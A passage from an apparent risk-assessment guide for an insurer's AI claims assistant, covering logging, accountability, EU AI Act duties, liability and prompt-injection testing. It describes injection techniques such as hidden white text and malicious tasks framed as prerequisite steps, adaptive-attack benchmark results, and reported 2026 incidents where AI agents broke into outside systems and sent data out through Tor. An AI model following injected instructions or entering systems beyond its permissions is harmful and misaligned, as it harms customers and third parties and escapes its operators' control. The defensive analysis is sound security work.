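If the assistant handles 600 claims a day, it will process another 1,800 during the three-day search for the letter, unless the insurer switches it off. Recording the source of each passage might reduce the search to a few minutes. Which company must keep each record depends on how the provider and deployer divide their responsibilities.

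Good records can show that the model read a certain letter and then proposed a payment, but not that the letter caused the proposal. To check, the investigator can rerun the claim several times with and without the letter, if the same version of the model is still available. An unannounced model update can therefore undermine an investigation even when the insurer's logs are perfect.

The July incident shows that an organisation can stop an attack much faster than it can understand it. AISI traced the unsanctioned behaviour to the period from 25 to 28 July, but its security team noticed only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Reviewing all 122 runs through automated scanning and expert reading took hours and days.

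Records are also of little use if a search misses them. Anthropic initially missed the January incident in its own tests because the AI agent it relied on to search the transcripts overlooked some of them. Staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August, about seven months later, while preparing material for METR.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, although it can't show whether the search would catch a very different kind of incident. The insurer can test its own search in a similar way by staging several incidents that leave different traces and counting how many it finds.

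### Three ways to enter opacity in the risk register

The insurer could treat opacity as a threat, a vulnerability or a factor that makes other risks larger and less certain. Suppose its register lists an old hostile letter that causes one false payment of €9,000 a week until someone removes it. The insurer would find the letter after one week if it had good records, but after four weeks with its present ones.

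| Opacity as | What the insurer writes | Effect on the false-payment entry |
|---|---|---|
| A threat of its own | A new line: "Nobody can explain what the assistant did" | None, but the new line needs its own likelihood and impact |
| A vulnerability | "The log does not name the source of each passage", within the existing entry | Gives the insurer a weakness to fix |
| A factor in other estimates | Four weeks to detection instead of one, and a wider range for the likelihood | Raises the loss from €9,000 to €36,000 and makes the estimate less certain |

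Polemi and Praça treat opacity as a threat, which keeps the problem visible and gives it an owner. However, "nobody can explain" does not describe a specific event and is too vague to estimate.

Recording a vulnerability leads most directly to a control when a log is missing a field, because an engineer can add it. Recording is less useful when the vulnerability lies in the model's internal workings, because the insurer cannot make them understandable and, in many cases, the vendor cannot either.

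Treating opacity as a factor fits the reasoning of ANSSI and of Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, who say that a lack of explainability may affect an organisation's ability to investigate a compromise and limit the damage. It records the harm from delay in the entries where that harm occurs. But if the same problem slightly worsens 30 entries, managers may never notice that one improvement would help with all 30. The insurer can avoid this by giving the problem a reference number and citing it in each entry.

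The poor records in the example add €27,000 to the cost of the incident. If the insurer raises the false-payment entry to €36,000 and also lists poor records separately at €27,000, the register shows €63,000 for an incident that would cost €36,000.

To avoid this double counting, the assessor can ask whether the harm would still occur if none of the other events in the register happened. The extra €27,000 depends on a false payment, so it belongs in the false-payment entry. A customer who can't contest an unexplained refusal would be harmed even without the other events, so that harm needs its own entry. The need for an explanation is also greater if the assistant makes the decision itself than if it only advises a claims handler.

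For the claims assistant, the insurer should use all three approaches, each for a different problem. A silent update is an event, so the insurer can list it as a threat. The missing source in the log is a vulnerability. The model's unexplained behaviour is a factor that widens the estimates for attacks that depend on the model. Once the engineers have fixed the log, the insurer should repeat the reconstruction exercise and update the detection time in every entry that uses it.

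## Assessing accountability failures

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for an action or outcome and has the evidence to do so. Without it, ordinary weaknesses go unfixed for longer. Even with perfect records, an investigator may trace a false payment to the letter that caused it but find that nobody was responsible for preventing such payments.

Suppose one team at the insurer runs the orchestrator and another runs the tool server. The code that connects them has a security flaw, and its maker publishes a fix. Each team assumes that the other will install it, so the flaw stays unpatched for months. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates and system operators to deliver them, but only the insurer can decide which of its employees installs them.

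Shared accounts can also make it hard to tell which agent acted. If the insurer adds an agent that books repairs and lets it use the claims assistant's account, the database log might show that the account opened 400 files on Tuesday, but not which agent opened them. Engineers would have to switch off both agents to be sure of stopping the right one.

An alert can also reach someone who has no authority to act on it. Suppose a monitoring tool flags a run of odd payments at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the operator on duty has to wait for a manager who returns at 8 a.m. on Monday. At 600 claims a day, arriving evenly, the assistant would process another 1,550 claims in those 62 hours.

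Finally, supplier and customer may each leave input filtering to the other. The model's vendor expects the insurer to screen its customers' emails, while the insurer assumes that a well-known model already resists hidden instructions. ETSI gives the duty to check and sanitise inputs to developers, data custodians and system operators, according to their access. That is sensible because they see different data, but each can wrongly believe that another has checked the inputs.

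In the risk register, a connection without an owner is a vulnerability, and the weekend's delay raises the impact of a false payment. If a claim is wrongly refused, the insurer and its supplier might each send the customer to the other, with neither willing to answer for the decision, and this harm needs its own entry.

### Articles 12, 25 and 26 of the AI Act

These three articles cover logs, cooperation between companies, and deployers' duties. They apply to high-risk systems from the same dates as Article 15, so they probably won't bind the insurer for its claims assistant, but the insurer can use them as a model.

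Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including the identity of the people who verified each result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record. A provider might therefore comply with a log that shows every proposed payment but not the person or rule that authorised it.

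Providers must keep the logs they control, according to Article 16(e) in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended law. Deployers must also keep the logs they control, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties might not cover a log that neither party controls. If only the model's vendor records which version of the model answered, a company building on the model needs a contract giving it access to that record.

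Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

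Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so it might not remove an insurer's duty to suspend a dangerous system.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For instance, an insurer that bought a claims assistant and used it to set health premiums would take on the provider's duties for that system, and the original provider would no longer have them.

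The original provider must still help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help has, since the July 2026 amendment, included supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so a buyer should check for one before signing.

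The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each component supplier, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment added AI models to the supplied items that the rule covers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study of this rule, had already counted models as components, so the change mainly removes doubt about whether they are covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The maker of a small open-source screening model would therefore not need an agreement with the provider.

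The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines. But CERRE warned that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow for. For example, an agreement with the model's vendor may not bind the cloud company that hosts the model.

### Answering for a model that the insurer cannot inspect

European insurance law already holds insurers responsible for AI systems that are not high-risk. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), from the EU's insurance supervisor, treats insurers as "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whether they developed the systems alone or with another company. Insurers can outsource some oversight work but not the responsibility, so they are responsible even for a language model whose training data and internal filters they have never seen.

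EIOPA recognises that a supplier's intellectual property rights may prevent an insurer from inspecting a model. It suggests compensating for this with contract clauses, external audits, testing and monitoring. In the opinion, EIOPA creates no new requirements but explains to national supervisors how it interprets the existing ones. Two years after publication, it plans to look at how they supervise insurers' AI.

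BETTER FINANCE, which represents savers and investors, argued in EIOPA's consultation that an insurer must remain liable to customers for damage from its use of AI, even if another company developed the system. Otherwise, an insurer could escape responsibility by outsourcing.

In *AI and accountability*, the law firm A&O Shearman calls companies that build on other developers' models the "squeezed middle". The insurer is in this position if its customers can claim their full loss from it but its contract with the vendor lets it recover very little.

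The insurer needs a substitute control for each thing it cannot inspect, and a person responsible for that control. If the vendor won't describe its filters against hidden instructions, a named engineer can send letters containing such instructions to a test copy of the system every week. ETSI requires a system operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls.

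### Owners, identities and authorisation records

The insurer can check accountability in four steps:

1. **Name one accountable owner for each component and connection.** The claims assistant has ten components and 20 connections, so there are 30 entries, although one person can own several. The owner of the receiving component should normally own the connection too, because that person can make the component refuse a bad message. For connections to the rented model, the owner must be someone at the insurer.
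2. **Give each agent its own identity.** The claims assistant, the booking agent and any test copies need separate accounts, and engineers should not use those accounts for their own work.
3. **Link every action to the person or rule that authorised it.** If the assistant sends routine letters without approval, the log should name the rule that allows this, its version and the manager who owns it.
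4. **Check that the owner can stop the component.** The owner needs the authority, the technical access and a deputy for nights and holidays.

An identity shows which agent acted, but not whose text led it to act. The authorisation record therefore also needs to include the documents the model read. The record for one payment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €900 to the garage for claim 4417 |
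| Agent | Claims assistant, live version |
| Model and system prompt | Exact version of each |
| Documents the model read | Customer's email, garage's invoice, one passage from the policy |
| Authority to propose the payment | Rule 7, version 3, owned by the head of motor claims |
| Authority to pay | Named claims handler, at 2:12 p.m., after opening the invoice |
| Limits of the approval | This amount and this bank account only |

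The last field guards against the swapped bank account in Zheng and Yang's example. The payment system should compare the final order with the approval and refuse any payment that differs.

To test the records, the assessor can pick 50 actions at random and try to trace each to a person or rule. Even if all 50 can be traced, some other actions may be untraceable. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on the untraceable share is then about 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the system makes 600 payments a day, up to about 36 of them could be untraceable.

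The last step needs a drill. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often rely on an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, their authority to decide, what should trigger intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens.

The insurer can raise a false alarm on a Sunday night and measure the time until the assistant's last action stops. Cancelling the assistant's key blocks new requests, but proposals already in the payment system and letters waiting to go out may remain. The drill should show whether the person on duty can stop those too.

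### Four connections in the claims assistant

The insurer's first responsibility table might look like this.

| Connection | Accountable owner | Supplier's part | Authority for each action | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email gateway to orchestrator | Orchestrator's lead engineer | Gateway's maker flags text that is invisible on the page | Rule: accept claims emails and label them as customer text | Duty engineer, by pausing new emails |
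| Orchestrator to language model | Orchestrator's lead engineer | Vendor gives notice of changes and keeps version records | Rule: send only documents relevant to the claim | Duty engineer, by cancelling the insurer's key to the model |
| Orchestrator to tool server | Tool server's lead engineer | None | Key for one agent and one claim | Duty engineer, by cancelling the agent's account |
| Tool server to email gateway | Email manager | Gateway's maker supplies security fixes | Rule for routine letters; named handler for letters containing medical data | Email manager, in office hours only |

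The last row has a gap because a hostile letter can arrive at any hour. The insurer could let the duty engineer hold outgoing letters as well.

The gap in the first row is easier to miss because the insurer's engineers may believe that the gateway's maker flags invisible text, although the contract never mentions it. The assessor should ask to see the clause that requires this, then send a test invoice with white text on a white background. If the gateway doesn't flag the text, the orchestrator's lead engineer has to arrange another check.

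### Evidence on agent identity and logging

The best available figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which found that only 28 per cent of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions everywhere. The organisations reported on themselves, so the true share may be lower.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) summarised earlier working sessions, where participants described a tension between adopting AI quickly and "unclear ownership for managing AI risk". They also considered identities critical, including those machines use with one another. NIST gave no numbers, so the summary shows that participants recognised the problem but not how common it is.

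Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. At the January workshop, NIST listed agent identity as a possible new project. That month, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access, with replies due by 9 March. For now, the insurer can give each agent its own ordinary service account rather than wait for a standard.

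Companies that keep logs may still be unable to use them. IAPP reported, without giving figures, that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that even leading AI companies can be slow to notice what their agents are doing. According to Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, OpenAI's agents made more than 17,600 automated attacks over four and a half days before they were cut off by the victim, Hugging Face, rather than by OpenAI. McKinney and Python wrote that AI developers detected most of this year's breaches only long afterwards because they monitored their tests inadequately.

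### Who should answer when an AI system enters outside systems?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' systems in 2026. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists an Australian government Medicare portal among the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the developer, the operator or whoever configured the system should be held responsible for such harm.

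The case for holding the developer responsible is that it trained the model and can change its behaviour. A template bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer would not count as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model.

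Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying the US rules for exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to advanced AI. Under those rules, a company can be liable even if it was careful, so victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. However, processing car-repair claims is much less dangerous than blasting, and a court would still have to decide whether the vendor or the insurer was carrying out the activity.

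Operators choose what an agent can access and can switch it off, which is a good reason to hold them responsible. Rutherford argued that any organisation whose agent can access outside systems may already have a legal problem. California's AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not specify how to divide liability among several defendants.

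The party that configured the system may have had the easiest way to prevent the harm. In Anthropic's test incidents, however, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor had left the internet connection open, so it is hard to say who configured it. The models also acted recklessly, so the configuration is not solely to blame.

Existing US law only partly settles who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected most civil cases to be decided on negligence. The victim would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier to argue after each new incident. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to prove if nobody meant the agent to break in. PYMNTS reported that judges have begun applying this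 law to disputes over agents, although recent precedent has narrowed its scope.

In most of the 2026 incidents, the same company developed and operated the model, so they are poor guides to the insurer's position. AISI's test in July is closer, since AISI was running Anthropic's model. Both AISI's settings and the model's behaviour contributed to that incident, so it is hard to justify holding either AISI or Anthropic solely responsible.

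*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. The first gives companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures, but it protects the public only if the audits are good. The second is a no-fault scheme, which can compensate victims quickly but may do less to discourage carelessness unless riskier companies pay more into it.

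The Future of Life Institute bill would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. That company must then try to recover the others' shares. This protects victims well, but it can be expensive for the company that is easiest to sue.

Suppose the claims assistant breaks into a garage's computer system and causes €90,000 of damage. A court attributes 60 per cent of the blame to the model's vendor, 30 per cent to the insurer and 10 per cent to a contractor who configured the tool server. The garage collects the full €90,000 from the insurer. The contractor owes the insurer €9,000. The vendor's share is €54,000, but its contract with the insurer caps its liability at €10,000. Even if both pay what they owe, the insurer bears €71,000 rather than its €27,000 share. The insurer should run this calculation on its real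 contracts before it connects the assistant to anyone else's systems.

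## Testing the components and the whole system

The insurer should test how easily an attacker could make the claims assistant cause harm before connecting it to real customers and garages. The insurer has to test the components, the connections and the whole system, because passing at one level does not guarantee passing at the next.

| Level | Example of a test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
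| Component | Give the screening model 500 honest and 500 hostile letters | What the language model does with the hostile letters that get through |
| Connection | Use the key for one claim to ask the tool server for another customer's file | Harm from requests that the tool server is right to allow |
| Whole system | Email hostile letters to a test copy and check whether money or data would leave | Attacks that nobody tried |

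A model can pass a component test and still fail in use. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained a prompt injection, most of them found on real websites. They asked 15 models to say whether a page contained an injection and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same page. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 per cent of pages, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

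The format in which a component receives text can also affect how well it detects injections. When Chen and colleagues converted the pages to Markdown, a simple text format, every injection remained intact, but the share that models detected fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for some types of attack. The insurer should therefore test the screening model on the text that its email gateway produces rather than on the original letters.

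Component tests need to include honest letters as well as hostile ones, because a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on attacks. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models in the detection test, but it flagged 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages. If the insurer's filter flagged 14 per cent of honest letters, it would hold up 84 of 600 honest claims a day.

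### What counts as a failure

Testers can't compare the assistant's reply with a single correct answer, because a claim letter has many acceptable answers. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The insurer can avoid much of this problem by listing actions that would be wrong for any letter, such as opening another customer's file, and checking the tool server's log for them.

Other actions are wrong only in context. A €900 payment might be correct for one claim and fraudulent for another. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, therefore also runs each task without the attack. If the agent does the same thing in both runs, the study does not attribute that action to the attack. The insurer should run each task several times with the attack and several times without it.

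The rule used to score attacks can hide real losses. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave an attack 0.4 points for making the model call the right tool and divided the other 0.6 among the tool's inputs. They counted the attack as successful only if it scored above 0.99. Suppose a fraudster wants the assistant to propose €9,000 for a certain claim and bank account, and the assistant proposes €8,900 instead. The attack scores 0.82: 0.4 for the tool, 0.2 each for the claim and the account, and 0.02 for filling in the amount field, even with the wrong amount. The rule counts this as a failed attack, although the insurer could lose €8,900. The rule suited the researchers' purpose of comparing models, but the insurer needs one based on harm.

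*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the other criteria, so its published attack success rate was 8.5 per cent.

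A language model judged whether the agents had hidden the attacks, scoring each reply from 0 to 10 with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. If the insurer uses a model as a judge, a person should check every apparent success and a sample of the apparent failures, because a judge that misses successful attacks makes the assistant look safer than it is.

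### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all fail. The probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
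|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If testers write ten hostile letters and make ten slightly different copies of each, the 100 results may provide little more information than ten would. Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6 per cent had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 per cent. Attacks probably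 succeeded almost at once in some test cases and hardly ever in others.

The chance of success also changes as attackers learn from their failures. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers broke 13 of 100 scenarios in their first 150 attempts on each, and another 21 in the next 170. They sped up even though they had already broken the easiest scenarios, but with numbers this small, some of the difference could be luck.

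Testers also need to state whether a percentage refers to attempts or to scenarios. In the competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants attacked it successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore separately reports the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works. For the insurer, the rate per scenario is usually more useful, because a fraudster who finds one letter that works can send it again.

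### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses hostile messages written in advance, often for older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds, revises the message and tries again. Fixed tests take few resources and are repeatable, so they are good for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old weakness, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

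Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, and checked the successes by hand.

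One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model continues to follow it. Fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request did not help, because the model treated the malicious task as part of that request. An attacker could similarly write in a letter to the insurer that the assistant must "verify" a second customer's file before it can settle the claim.

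Later studies found smaller but still large gaps between results for fixed and adaptive attacks. PIGuard, a filter that detects prompt injection, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of attacks succeeded once they adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that had done well in fixed tests. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it exaggerates the gap.

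Chen and colleagues started from injections found on real websites and let an attacking model revise each one up to 64 times, on 1,024 tasks.

| Target | Original injection succeeded | Adapted injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the original injections but was about three times as vulnerable to the adapted ones. An insurer that relied on the fixed test would therefore have chosen the more vulnerable model.

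The attackers found it easier to change an agent's answer than to make it change something in the outside world. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 41 per cent of tasks that targeted the answer and 8 per cent of those that targeted an outside change. This matters for the claims assistant because the claims handler relies on its summary. A fraudster may not need the model to request a false payment if they can get it to describe an inflated invoice as routine.

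Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model, has held up better. In *AutoDojo*, five defences did well against fixed attacks, and Progent was the only one of them that adaptive attacks did not weaken. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), 4.2 per cent of standard attacks and 2.6 per cent of adaptive ones got past it. The study warns that its adaptive attack may have been weak.

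That warning applies to any adaptive test that finds nothing. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tested its defence with an automated attacker that learns from partial success. In most set-ups the attacker had no partial success to learn from, so it could not improve. The paper rightly declines to count this as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

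### What current models score

The strongest published test of recent models is by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (November 2026). They built 100 tasks in which a tool's reply contained a hidden instruction to do something unrelated, such as recording a patient's blood pressure when the task was to book a tutor. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams searched for wording that would make the tested model follow the hidden instruction. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and together had 320 attempts per task. The table gives the results with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

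| Model under attack | Tasks that resisted 150 attempts | Tasks that resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but attacks succeeded against even the best one in a third of the tasks. The choice of attacker matters too. When weaker Gemini models carried out the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in 99 to 100 per cent of tasks at 150 attempts, so a tester using one of those models could have reported in good faith that Argon was almost immune.

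The hidden instructions were mostly harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one for other reasons. *On Task, Off Track* compares harmless and harmful instructions. It also tests goals close to what the user had asked for, which are harder to spot than unrelated ones. On one set of tasks, fixed attacks on Claude Opus 5 never succeeded in three attempts. Attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time, and attacks that aimed for a harmful result succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 2.1, 32.0 and 14.7 per cent. The insurer's testers should therefore try to turn a €900 payment into €9,000, as well as try to make the assistant do something unrelated to the user's request.

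Suppliers publish their own test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the card. An earlier Anthropic document reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. These results help compare models, but they can't replace testing the claims assistant, which has its own tools, prompt and permissions.

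### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Experiments can show that particular defences fail, but not that every future defence will. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), Vassilev argued that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, policies and other checks that block forbidden requests. Vassilev adapted the argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

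Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and the program can verify a proof of it. In the first version of the argument, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If one were the longest, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to the front and make a longer one.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
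3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. This program is short, because the only part that grows is the number n, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. A million takes only 20. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just confirmed. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

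A second version of the proof covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but notes that the proof doesn't show how to find them. NIST, where Vassilev works, concludes from this that defenders should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

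The practical advice is good, but the proof does not fully support the conclusion. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. A filter that blocked everything would stop every adversarial prompt, although it would be useless. Step 3 even assumes that a program can go through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires some way of identifying them. To show that every useful filter lets some attacks through, the proof would also have to link the unprovable statement to the filter's decision. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are better evidence that filters fail in practice, and unlike the proof, they give some idea of how often.

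The proof also doesn't show that permissions must fail. Vassilev lists access rules and approval workflows among the guardrails, but the theorems concern checkers that judge prompts. The insurer's tool server doesn't have to judge a prompt to compare the policy number in a request with the one on the key, so it refuses a wrong number whatever the customer's letter said.

Engineers can test this kind of control without finding a successful prompt injection. They assume the model has obeyed the attacker, and send the tool server the request the attacker would want. The control can still contain a bug, and it can't prevent harm that the permissions allow, such as an inflated payment on the claimant's own claim. But it should return the same result for the same request, so testers can cover different kinds of request instead of repeating the same one hundreds of times.

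### When a test misleads

**The test environment differs from the real one.** VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, although most attacks eventually succeeded in the graphical interface. A result from a coding tool is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that reads letters. A test can also be harsher than real use in one way and more lenient in another. Participants in the public competition could see the conversation before they wrote their attacks, which a stranger emailing the insurer could not. But they had only one turn with the agent, while a fraudster can write several letters about the same claim. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing each attack on many different conversation histories, since a real attacker doesn't know what the user has already discussed.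 Results can also be distorted if the model recognises the test.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so their figures describe the models and not Google's products. Anthropic likewise tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. This is a sensible way to study a model, but it usually makes the product look worse than it is. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. The insurer would make a more dangerous mistake if it relied on a score that the vendor measured with a safeguard the insurer has never turned on.

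**The model has changed.** The competition tested models from 2025, and its organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Settings can also matter. The same attacks worked on Kimi K2 35 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Test results should therefore include the exact version and settings, and the insurer needs to test again when either changes.

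**The tester has an interest in the result.** AI companies helped to sponsor the competition, and some of their employees were among its authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants to reduce the risk of favouritism. *BrowseSafe++* was led from Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and the team's own detector did best in its tests. The team had trained that detector on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage over the general-purpose models.

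A tester with a stake in the result can still produce useful evidence. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. When Chen and colleagues tested seven models under adaptive attack, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, though attackers still succeeded in 31 per cent of tasks. Anthropic's claim was true, but a buyer who read only that claim would not have learned the attackers' success rate.

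If a vendor pays for the test, the insurer should ask who chose the attacks, how many attempts the tester made and whether the attacks could adapt. The insurer should also write some hostile letters and keep them from the vendor and the tester, so nobody can prepare the model for them.

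## Estimating likelihood and impact

The insurer can learn from its tests how often a hostile letter succeeds against the model. It also needs to know how many such letters will arrive and what a successful one would cost. It can express likelihood as the number of harmful events it expects in a year, and impact as the average cost of one event. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss, which the insurer can compare with the price of a control.

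### The hostile letter in figures

Take the attack in which hidden instructions in a letter make the assistant send a fraudster other customers' records. The figures are invented.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hostile letters that arrive in a year | 12 |
| Chance that the model follows the instructions | 5% |
| Chance that the tool server then allows the lookup | 50% |
| Chance that the records then leave in a letter | 40% |
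| Cost of one leak | €400,000 |

The calculation is:

12 × 5% × 50% × 40% = 0.12 leaks a year

0.12 × €400,000 = €48,000 a year

Each percentage applies only to letters that have passed the previous step. The tool server's log might show that the server allows 99 per cent of lookups, but nearly all of those come from honest claims. The calculation uses the share of lookups the server allows when the model is obeying an attacker.

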